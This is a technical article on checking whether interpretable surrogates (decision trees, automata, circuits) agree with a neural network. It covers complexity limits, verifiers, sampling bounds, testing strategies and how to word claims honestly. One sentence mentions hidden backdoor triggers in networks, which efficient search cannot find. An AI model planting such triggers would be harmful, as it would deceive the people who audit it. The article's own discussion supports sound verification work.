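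These results apply to an idealised network whose internal values can have any number of digits. A real network stores each value in a fixed number of bits, so it has a finite number of possible states and is a finite automaton. Standard algorithms can compare two finite automata exactly, in time polynomial in their numbers of states. Whether a real recurrent network matches a surrogate is therefore decidable in principle, but a network with 100 internal values of 32 bits each has up to 2^3200 possible states, which is far too many to go through.

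Limiting the length of the strings also makes the problem decidable. Marzouk proves that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, whether or not P equals NP. The result matters less in practice, because the difficulty comes from limits such as a trillion, which takes only 13 digits to write. With a one-letter alphabet, there are m + 1 strings of length m or less, and a tester can easily try them all if m is 1,000. A tester can also check every string of up to 20 bits.

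### Estimating a rate and deciding whether it is zero

Estimating the disagreement rate is much easier than deciding whether it is zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random draws are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however many variables there are.

Suppose a formula with 100 variables is true for exactly one choice of values. Let f be a network that computes the formula, and let g be a surrogate that always outputs 0. They disagree on one input in 2^100. An estimate of zero for the disagreement rate is accurate to within one in a billion, but it wrongly implies that f and g never disagree. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two would be hard, because the estimate would have to be zero when the rate is zero and positive otherwise, which would determine whether f and g ever disagree.

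Hardness results are about the worst case, and many instances are easy. Programs for solving satisfiability often handle engineering formulas with many thousands of variables, although no known method is fast on all formulas. Likewise, a tester can immediately confirm that a network agrees with an exact copy of itself. The networks in the proofs compute chosen formulas, and a network trained on pictures of digits may or may not be much easier to analyse. Researchers can't tell from theory alone, so they have to build verifiers and see how they perform. Hidden triggers of the kind that Feng and Stiller mention are at the hard extreme, because no efficient search can find them under standard cryptographic assumptions.

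### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a region, without running the inputs one by one. Most verifiers were built for single networks, so the first step is to join f and g into one model that feeds the same input to both. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) stacks the two networks layer by layer and adds a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. The verifier must then prove that the joined model's output never exceeds the tolerance.

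It does this by calculating bounds. If each input lies in a known range, the verifier can work out a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. A small example shows how this works and where it loses precision. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and g(x) = x.

f and g are always equal, because f(x) is x whether x is positive or negative. But ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so a verifier that tracks only ranges can only bound f between −1 and 1. g also lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier can only bound the gap between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but useless, because the ranges don't record that both models depend on the same x.

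A better method bounds each unit with formulas in x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first puts f(x) between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. When the verifier subtracts g(x), the x cancels, and the gap is at most 0.5. This proves the universal claim for any tolerance of 0.5 or more.

For a smaller tolerance, the verifier splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so f(x) is x and the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 when x is negative. Two cases are enough here, but a network with k units that could be either on or off can need up to 2^k cases. With 40 such units, that is about a trillion cases, as many as there are strings in the 40-bit example. In practice, many cases are impossible or need no further splitting. A smaller region also helps, because more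 of the units stay on or stay off throughout it.

A verifier can prove that f and g agree, find an input on which they disagree, or run out of time, which is not evidence of agreement. A proof also depends on the verifier's arithmetic being accurate. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* reports that, during the development of its tool, a linear-programming solver sometimes returned drastically different results for the same problem, depending on which problems it had solved before. The tool was therefore switched to more precise numbers, and an exact solver now confirms each case before the tool rules it out.

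Their tool compared pairs of small networks, some of which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have only five inputs. For each of these, the tool took 85 to 327 seconds to prove that the network agreed with a retrained or smaller version to within 0.05. An older tool based on integer programming failed to finish three of these four proofs in three hours. For networks that classify digits on an 8 × 8 grid of pixels, the older tool was faster on four of five pairs. Each proof covered only a region of the possible inputs. The researchers had trained the pairs to agree on these regions, and they chose the size of each region to make it difficult for the first version of their tool.

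They also tested the tool on 900 regions, and it found a disagreement in 890 of them within two minutes, while the older tool found one in 315 at best. They had chosen the regions by drawing random inputs until the two networks disagreed, then centring a region on each such input, so running both networks on the centres would have found a disagreement in all 900. The experiment shows that the new tool is better than the old one at finding disagreements, but not that it finds any that random sampling would miss.

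### Networks with similar weights

A verifier can do much better when f and g have the same layout and nearly the same weights, as when g is a copy of f with rounded weights. Suppose a unit in f computes x and the matching unit in g computes 0.999x, for x between −1 and 1. If the verifier uses only the separate range of each unit, it can conclude only that the gap between them is at most 1.999, but the actual gap is at most 0.001. Differential verification bounds this gap directly, unit by unit.

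If a and b are the values of one layer in f and g, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights W_f and W_g, then the new gap is

W_f a − W_g b = W_f (a − b) + (W_f − W_g) b.

Both terms are small if the previous gap and the difference in weights are small. A ReLU unit can't increase the gap, because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| is never more than |a − b|. The gap may still grow from layer to layer, but it starts at zero, since both networks receive the same input.

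The method's speed depends heavily on how similar the two networks' weights are. In the 2021 experiments, an early differential verifier called ReluDiff quickly proved agreement between networks whose weights differed by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained networks, where the average difference was about 0.48, it was much slower than the path-enumeration tool and timed out for small tolerances.

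*Revisiting Differential Verification* introduced a newer tool, VeryDiff, which combines the method with formulas like those in the example above. In checks of numerical agreement, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as competing tools in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times as fast in the ninth. On networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, where g was a pruned copy of f, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier.

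The method didn't help with labels, and the paper argues that no version of differential verification would. A large region nearly always contains inputs where two labels are almost tied. At those inputs, even a tiny difference between the two networks' scores could change the label, so the verifier needs the scores themselves. The paper therefore proposes a weaker claim, that the labels match wherever the network is confident. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many of these claims as α,β-CROWN.

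This approach suits compressed copies of a network. Trees and automata have no units that correspond to the network's, so the difference between the two can't be tracked from layer to layer. A circuit has the same weights as the network, but replacing the excluded components can greatly change the values inside it.

### Circuits that pass on three images

Hadad and colleagues applied a verifier to circuits. They start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the remaining circuit still passes a test. In the standard version, the circuit's output has to stay within a tolerance of the network's on a few images. In the verified version, the verifier, α,β-CROWN, has to prove that the output stays within the tolerance for every small change to those images. The table shows how often the standard circuits also met the stricter requirement, and how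 much computation each version took.

| Dataset | Standard circuits that held throughout | Time, standard | Time, verified | Components kept, standard | Components kept, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 of 72 | 19.2 of 72 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 of 48 | 29.6 of 48 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 of 31 | 15.8 of 31 |
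| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 of 8 | 6.8 of 8 |

The verified circuits necessarily held in 100% of cases, because the procedure removed a component only when the removal passed verification. Hadad and colleagues left out the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier couldn't determine whether a standard circuit held.

The paper calls the standard version "sampling-based", but according to an appendix, this version tested each circuit on only three images, all of the same class. It never drew random inputs from the region around them. It also used the same three images to decide which components to remove, so they weren't a fresh sample. The experiment shows that matching a network on three images is weak evidence about nearby images, but it didn't test circuits that had passed a few hundred random draws from the region.

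Random draws might not have caught many more of the failures, though. Suppose the gap between a circuit and the network changes linearly with each of 784 pixels, and all the pixels matter equally. The gap is then largest when every pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that widens it. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the largest gap is nearly 50 standard deviations from the typical one. No realistic number of random draws would come close to it, but a search that follows the gradient would reach it in one step if the region were small enough for the gap to stay linear. Comparing the verifier with such a search would have been more informative.

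The percentages also depend on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46% of the standard circuits held when each pixel could change by 0.005, 19.2% when it could change by 0.01, and none when it could change by 0.05. At 0.05, the verified circuits kept almost 29 of the 31 neurons on average. A guarantee over a larger region can therefore require a circuit that is barely simpler than the full network.

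A looser tolerance is easier to meet, but it can make circuits less reliable because it also lets the procedure remove more components. On TaxiNet, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 1.2 reduced the share of standard circuits that held from 32.1% to 6.1%. The measure of agreement also matters. On MNIST, 73% of circuits held when they only had to preserve half of the top label's original lead over the runner-up, compared with 6% when every score had to stay within 4.0 of the network's.

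A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the values of the excluded components. A circuit passed if it stayed within the tolerance for all the values those components could take when the network received a nearby image. Between 33% and 63% of circuits built by the usual methods, which set the excluded components to zero or to their averages, passed. Each choice of values defines a different surrogate, so a proof covers a family of surrogates. The proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit.

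### The scale of current verifiers

The four networks in Hadad and colleagues' experiments were small. The largest, the traffic-sign network, had about 270,000 parameters, and the digit network had about 10,000. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million. Verifying a circuit in a language model would also involve attention layers, which are harder to bound than ReLU units because they multiply values together. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification techniques "remain limited for state-of-the-art models", but expect the techniques to keep improving.

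The regions were also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region around one MNIST image at a radius of 0.01 contains about one part in 10^1332 of all possible images. Nearly all the rest are meaningless noise, so leaving them out matters less than the fraction suggests. But each proof covers only the regions around three images and does not extend to a fourth image of the same digit. A tester could instead verify the regions around a random sample of images. If 299 regions all pass, then with 95% confidence the claim holds around at least 99% of images from the same source. The tester would then have a proof for every input in the sampled regions and a statistical bound on how often the claim fails in other regions.

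### Structure that makes global checks cheap

Some models have properties that allow a tester to check a whole domain with few runs. The most striking case is a pair of polynomials. Suppose that f − g is a polynomial of degree at most k that isn't identically zero. With one variable, it can be zero at no more than k points. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If the tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a set S of numbers, then

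P(f = g) ≤ k / |S|,

where |S| is the size of the set. With |S| = 100k, two different polynomials look the same on one draw at most 1% of the time, and on five draws at most once in 10 billion. A clean sample is then strong evidence for the universal claim itself, and the number of variables doesn't matter.

In the flat version of the 40-bit example, the gap is a polynomial of degree 24. It is the product of 24 factors, one for each key bit, where the factor is x if the pattern has a 1 in that position and 1 − x if it has a 0. If the inputs are bits, S has only two members, so the lemma gives no useful limit. But if the tester can feed the models whole numbers from 0 to 2,399, a single random input shows a gap at least 99% of the time. Because no bit appears in more than one factor, a gap on any input implies a gap on some string of bits.

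To use the lemma, the tester must know that both models compute such polynomials and be able to run them, with exact arithmetic, on numbers outside their intended inputs. Networks with ReLU units don't compute polynomials. The lemma also doesn't make satisfiability easy, because the polynomials that represent formulas usually contain repeated variables. For example, x(1 − x) is zero when x is 0 or 1 but not at other numbers, so a nonzero value at 7 doesn't imply a nonzero value at either bit. The lemma tests only for exact equality, so it can't confirm that two slightly different models stay within a tolerance.

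Smoothness makes it easier to check every input when there are few input variables. Suppose the tester can prove a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the output gap changes by at most L times the largest change in any input variable. The tester divides the domain into small cells and runs both models at the centre of each. If every point is within r of its cell's centre in each variable, and the gap at every centre is at most τ − Lr, then the gap is at most τ everywhere.

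With L = 10 and inputs between 0 and 1, cells of width 0.01 put every input within 0.005 of a centre, so the tester has to allow 0.05 for changes between centres. Two inputs require 10,000 cells. Five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, require 10 billion, which take just under three hours to check at a million a second. 64 pixels require 10^128. L must also be proved, for example by multiplying together limits on how much each layer can stretch its input, rather than estimated from the largest slope in a sample. Provable values of L are often so high that the cells have to be extremely small. Trees and automata have no such bound because their outputs change in jumps.

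Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. In effect, they compared each network with a surrogate that always outputs the largest number. With four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every input takes about 17 million runs and gives the exact disagreement rate. They looked for shorter proofs based on how the network finds the largest number, for example by giving larger numbers more attention.

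"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Each proof gives a certain lower limit on accuracy over all inputs, which is equivalent to an upper limit on the disagreement rate. Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but the limits loosened less when the proof was based on a more faithful account of the network. The main obstacle was small errors in the network's weights that follow no pattern. A short proof can't examine each error, so it has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, and this assumption loosens the limit further with each part of the network.

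## Dividing the effort and wording the claim

A proof usually covers only small parts of a domain, so most testers have to divide a limited budget between random draws, directed search and verification. Each supports a different claim, and the best split depends on which claim the user needs.

### Splitting a fixed budget

When a random sample shows no disagreements, doubling its size halves the bound on the disagreement rate. A tester can therefore move a small share of the evaluations from random draws to a search without raising the bound much. Moving a share s makes the bound 1/(1 − s) times as large. For example, 60,000 random draws with no disagreements give a bound of 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence. Moving a tenth of those evaluations to a search raises the bound by 11%, moving half doubles it, and moving nine tenths makes it ten times as large.

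What the search offers in return depends on its detection probability d and its cost. Let m be the number of random draws the tester could make in the time the search takes, so a gradient step that takes as long as three draws counts as three. Those m draws would find a disagreement with the same probability d if the disagreement rate were about

−ln(1 − d) / m.

For a search with d = 0.9 that uses as many evaluations as 5,000 draws, this rate is 0.046%, or about 1 in 2,200. The search is more likely than random draws to find disagreements rarer than this, provided they resemble the seeds on which the tester measured d, and less likely to find more common ones. Suppose the tester has already made 30,000 draws without finding a disagreement, which bounds the rate at 1 in 10,000. Even if the rate were that high, another 5,000 draws would have only a 39% chance of finding a disagreement, so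 the search is a better use of the next 5,000 evaluations.

Measuring d usually takes far more computation than the search. With 20 seeds, the tester runs the search 21 times, which takes 105,000 evaluations here. Using fewer seeds saves time but weakens the result. A search that finds five out of five seeds supports a d of only 0.55, so if it then finds no disagreement on the real surrogate, the odds of a match roughly double. A tester who skips seeding may still find a disagreement, but learns little if the search finds none.

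A sensible number of draws depends on what the user needs. If a disagreement rate of 0.1% is good enough, 3,000 draws without a disagreement establish it, and the rest of the budget can go to searching and seeding. A user who cares only about average behaviour may not need a search. If someone may deliberately choose inputs that cause disagreements, a modest sample is enough to catch the common errors, and most of the effort should go to search and proof.

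### When random testing beats a systematic method

Software engineers have argued about a similar choice since the late 1970s. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), one textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while another recommended it for a program's final test. The alternative was partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests some from each. When the surrogate is a decision tree, the inputs that end at each leaf form a natural class.

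Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing by simulation. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 classes, ran one partition test in each, and gave random testing the same total number of tests. In each class, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Random testing could therefore take less work overall if dividing the inputs took much effort.

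Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they varied the simulation's settings more widely. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case. They noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should. At that rate, 75 random draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure, so the original comparison provides little evidence about rare disagreements.

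Hamlet and Taylor then tried a model in which random inputs rarely reached 24 of the 25 classes. When overall failure rates were low, partition testing was clearly better if each of those classes had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps when the tester has good reason to suspect particular classes. They suggested concentrating on code by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures and code that makes its designer uneasy. For surrogates, the equivalent might be leaves with few training examples, or states that the extraction procedure had to repair repeatedly.

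Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with formulas. They assumed that the classes don't overlap, that both methods use the same number of tests, and that testers draw inputs uniformly and with replacement. If a share r_i of class i fails and the tester draws n_i inputs from it, partition testing misses every failure with probability

(1 − r_1)^(n_1) × (1 − r_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − r_k)^(n_k).

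Random testing misses every failure with probability (1 − r)^n, where r is the overall failure rate and n is the total number of tests. Partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and samples from each, can be more or less likely to miss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs fail, and the tester puts each of 99 harmless inputs in its own class and all the others in one large class. One test per class has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while 100 random tests have a 63% chance. If one class had contained only failing inputs, partition testing would have been certain to find a failure.

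Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Later work, which Chen and colleagues summarise, extended this to classes of any size, provided the number of tests in each is proportional to its size. This holds because a geometric mean can't exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the product above is at most (1 − r)^n.

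This result applies to surrogates. If 10% of inputs from the reference distribution P reach a leaf, the tester can take exactly 10% of the sample from that leaf, drawing those inputs from P restricted to the leaf. A surrogate with a high disagreement rate is then no more likely to pass than under ordinary sampling, so the clean-sample bound still holds. With any other allocation, the bound may fail.

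### The cost of each test

A systematic method also needs time to analyse the program. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, asked how much slower each systematic test can be before random testing becomes more efficient. They imagined an ideal method that can divide the inputs into k classes, where either every input in a class fails or none does. It tests one input from each class, in random order, and each test takes c times as long as a random one. The goal for both methods is to reach classes that together contain a share x of all inputs.

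The limit on c follows from a short calculation. After n random draws, a class with probability p remains untested with probability at most e^(−np), so on average it adds at most p · e^(−np) to the untested share. This quantity never exceeds 1/(en), whatever p is, so all k classes together leave at most k/(en) untested. Random testing therefore needs at most about k/(e(1 − x)) draws to reach the share x on average. The systematic method needs xk tests, at a total cost of xkc. Random testing wins if

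c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

The limit is 4.1 for x = 90% and 37 for x = 99%. The systematic method can lose to random testing well below these limits. In Böhme and Paul's simulations with 1,000 classes, it lost at x = 99% when its tests took seven times as long as random ones.

The limits are very different if the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, a few classes contained almost all the inputs, and the 20 errors were mostly in tiny classes. Random testing found fewer than three errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take 100 times as long per test as random testing and still find as many errors in the same total time.

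Böhme and Paul also describe a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new class exceeds the time a systematic test takes. With 1,000 equal classes and c = 5, it switches after finding 800 of them. In the bracket experiment by Weiss and colleagues, random strings similarly found the first disagreement sooner than the directed search but took far longer to find the second. When errors are common, the choice of method hardly matters. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people. Random testing found an error in every network, in 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for their directed method.

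None of this theory covers a search that follows the output gap from one input to the next. Such a search can be hundreds of thousands of times faster than random sampling, as in the graded 40-bit example. Böhme and Paul deliberately leave out searches for a single failing input because, they say, finding none "does not inspire any degree of confidence" that the program is correct. That is too strong if the tester has measured the search's detection probability on seeds, but fair otherwise.

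### An order of work

The order of the tests matters because a repair can invalidate earlier results. The following order avoids most of the problems.

1. Fix the domain, the tolerance τ and the reference distribution P in writing.
2. Draw a random sample from P and set it aside without comparing the models on it.
3. Search for disagreements, starting with a separate batch of cheap random draws and switching to a directed search when they stop finding anything new.
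4. Repair the surrogate whenever the search finds a disagreement, then search again. After the last repair, plant seeds in copies of the surrogate and measure how many the search finds.
5. Compare the network with the final surrogate on the sample from step 2.
6. Verify the small regions where an error would cost most.

The sample in step 5 still counts as fresh because nobody used it to build or repair the surrogate. If it contains a disagreement, the tester can either report the resulting upper limit and stop, or repair the surrogate and draw a new sample, made slightly larger to correct for repeated tests. The tester also needs a new, slightly larger sample after repairing the surrogate to fix a disagreement that the verifier found in step 6. A tester who expects the verifier to find problems should run it before step 5 to avoid wasting the sample.

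The purpose determines which disagreements to look for in step 3. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable a program is after its testers have repaired the failures they found. The method that finds failures most often can leave the program less reliable than another method would, if it mainly finds failures that hardly ever occur in use.

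Suppose a surrogate has two separate faults, one affecting 1 in 1,000 inputs and the other 1 in a million. A directed search finds the rare fault 90% of the time and the common one 10% of the time. A thousand random draws find the common fault 63% of the time and almost never find the rare one. The search is more likely to find at least one fault, but after any faults found are repaired, the average disagreement rate is 0.09% with the search and 0.037% with the draws. The draws are therefore better for a user concerned with typical inputs, while a user concerned about an attacker needs both faults repaired.

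Verification can also improve the rate bound. If inputs from P fall in the verified region with known probability v, the tester can draw all n test inputs from outside it. If the test finds no disagreements, the bound on the overall disagreement rate is about (1 − v) · 3/n. Verifying a region that contains 90% of inputs makes the bound ten times tighter. However, inputs often rarely fall in the regions where errors do the most harm, and verifying those regions hardly changes the bound.

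### Keeping search results out of the rate

Suppose 30,000 random draws show no disagreement, and a search of 5,000 evaluations then finds 12. The pooled rate of 12 in 35,000, or 0.034%, doesn't estimate anything the user cares about, because the search chose its inputs for their chance of causing disagreement. In the graded 40-bit example, a search can reach the disagreement set D in 41 evaluations and then produce thousands more disagreements by changing only the free bits. Almost all its inputs would cause disagreement, although the true rate is 6 in 100 million.

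A failed search doesn't count as extra random draws either, so its 5,000 evaluations can't lower the bound of 1 in 10,000. The exception is a search that draws inputs with known probabilities, because the tester can then weight the results.

The tester should report the 12 disagreements as a separate result and describe them so that users can judge how serious they are. If the tester doesn't repair the surrogate, the bound of 1 in 10,000 still holds, because it comes only from the random draws.

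### A complete report

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a small neural network sets a coolant valve from six sensor readings. Engineers want to replace it with a decision tree that operators can read. They count a disagreement when the network's and the tree's valve settings differ by more than 5 percentage points. The domain is every combination of readings within the sensors' ranges, and P is the distribution of readings at a moment chosen at random from last year's log.

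A directed search found three disagreements in earlier versions of the tree, and the engineers repaired each one. They then searched the final tree with a budget of 5,000 evaluations and found none. A colleague who hadn't designed the search used a program to plant 20 random errors in copies of the tree, by moving a threshold or changing a leaf's value. The search found 18 of them with the same budget. The engineers then compared the models on 30,000 random draws, which they had set aside at the start, and found no disagreements. A verifier then proved that the settings stay within the tolerance for all readings with the temperature between 180 and 200 °C and the pressure between 8 and 10 bar.

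| Result | What the engineers can write | What they can't write |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean draws | "With 95% confidence, the tree and the network disagree on at most 1 in 10,000 readings drawn at random from last year's log." | "The tree will match the network 99.99% of the time." |
| Failed search, 18 of 20 seeds found | "A search of 5,000 evaluations found no disagreement. With 95% confidence, it finds at least 72% of errors like those we planted." | "There is a 90% chance that the tree has no errors." |
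| One verified region | "The two settings never differ by more than 5 points at 180 to 200 °C and 8 to 10 bar." | "The tree is verified", or "The tree is safe at high temperatures." |

The first stronger sentence leaves out the confidence level and relies on next year's readings resembling last year's. If the plant changes its process, the engineers need a new sample, but the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how often each reading occurs.

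The 90% in the second stronger sentence is the share of seeds found, not the probability that the tree has no errors. That probability also depends on a prior. If any real errors resemble the seeds, the failed search multiplies the odds of a complete match by at least 3.5. A factor of 3.5 raises a prior of 50% to 78% and a prior of 10% to 28%. The report should give the factor so that readers can apply it to their own priors. It should also describe the two errors the search missed. If both were very small threshold shifts, readers will know that the search is weaker on those.

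The third stronger sentence turns a result about one region into a claim about the whole tree or about safety. The proof shows that the tree matches the network in that region, but the network may output a dangerous setting there.

The verified region also shows why a large random sample may not be enough. If only 0.3% of the log falls in this region, about 90 of the 30,000 draws came from it. Those 90 draws alone would give an upper bound of about 3% on the disagreement rate there, which is probably too high for the conditions in which a wrong valve setting would do the most damage.

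### Signs of an overstated claim

Readers can often recognise an exaggerated claim without repeating the tests. Four signs are especially common.

- The report gives a percentage but no distribution. Böhme and Paul give the example of a program that reads XML, a structured text format. Nearly all random strings are invalid XML, so a single random test could seem to show that the program works on more than 99.9% of its inputs. It might still fail on every valid file.
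- The report gives the search's budget but no detection rate. Ten million evaluations may sound thorough, but in the flat 40-bit example, a search of that length would miss the disagreement more than half the time. Readers should ask how many planted disagreements the same search found, who planted them and what kinds they were.
- The testers repaired the surrogate and then tested it on the same inputs. Hamlet and Taylor warn that tests lose their significance once programmers have corrected the faults those tests exposed. They consider a final test assembled from debugging tests particularly untrustworthy. A jump to perfect agreement after a repair, on a sample of exactly the same size as before, is a reason to ask whether the inputs were new.
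- The report describes "no counterexample found" as equivalence. If the report mentions only a search, and no proof or complete enumeration, readers should take the claim to be that this search failed, and look for its budget and detection rate.
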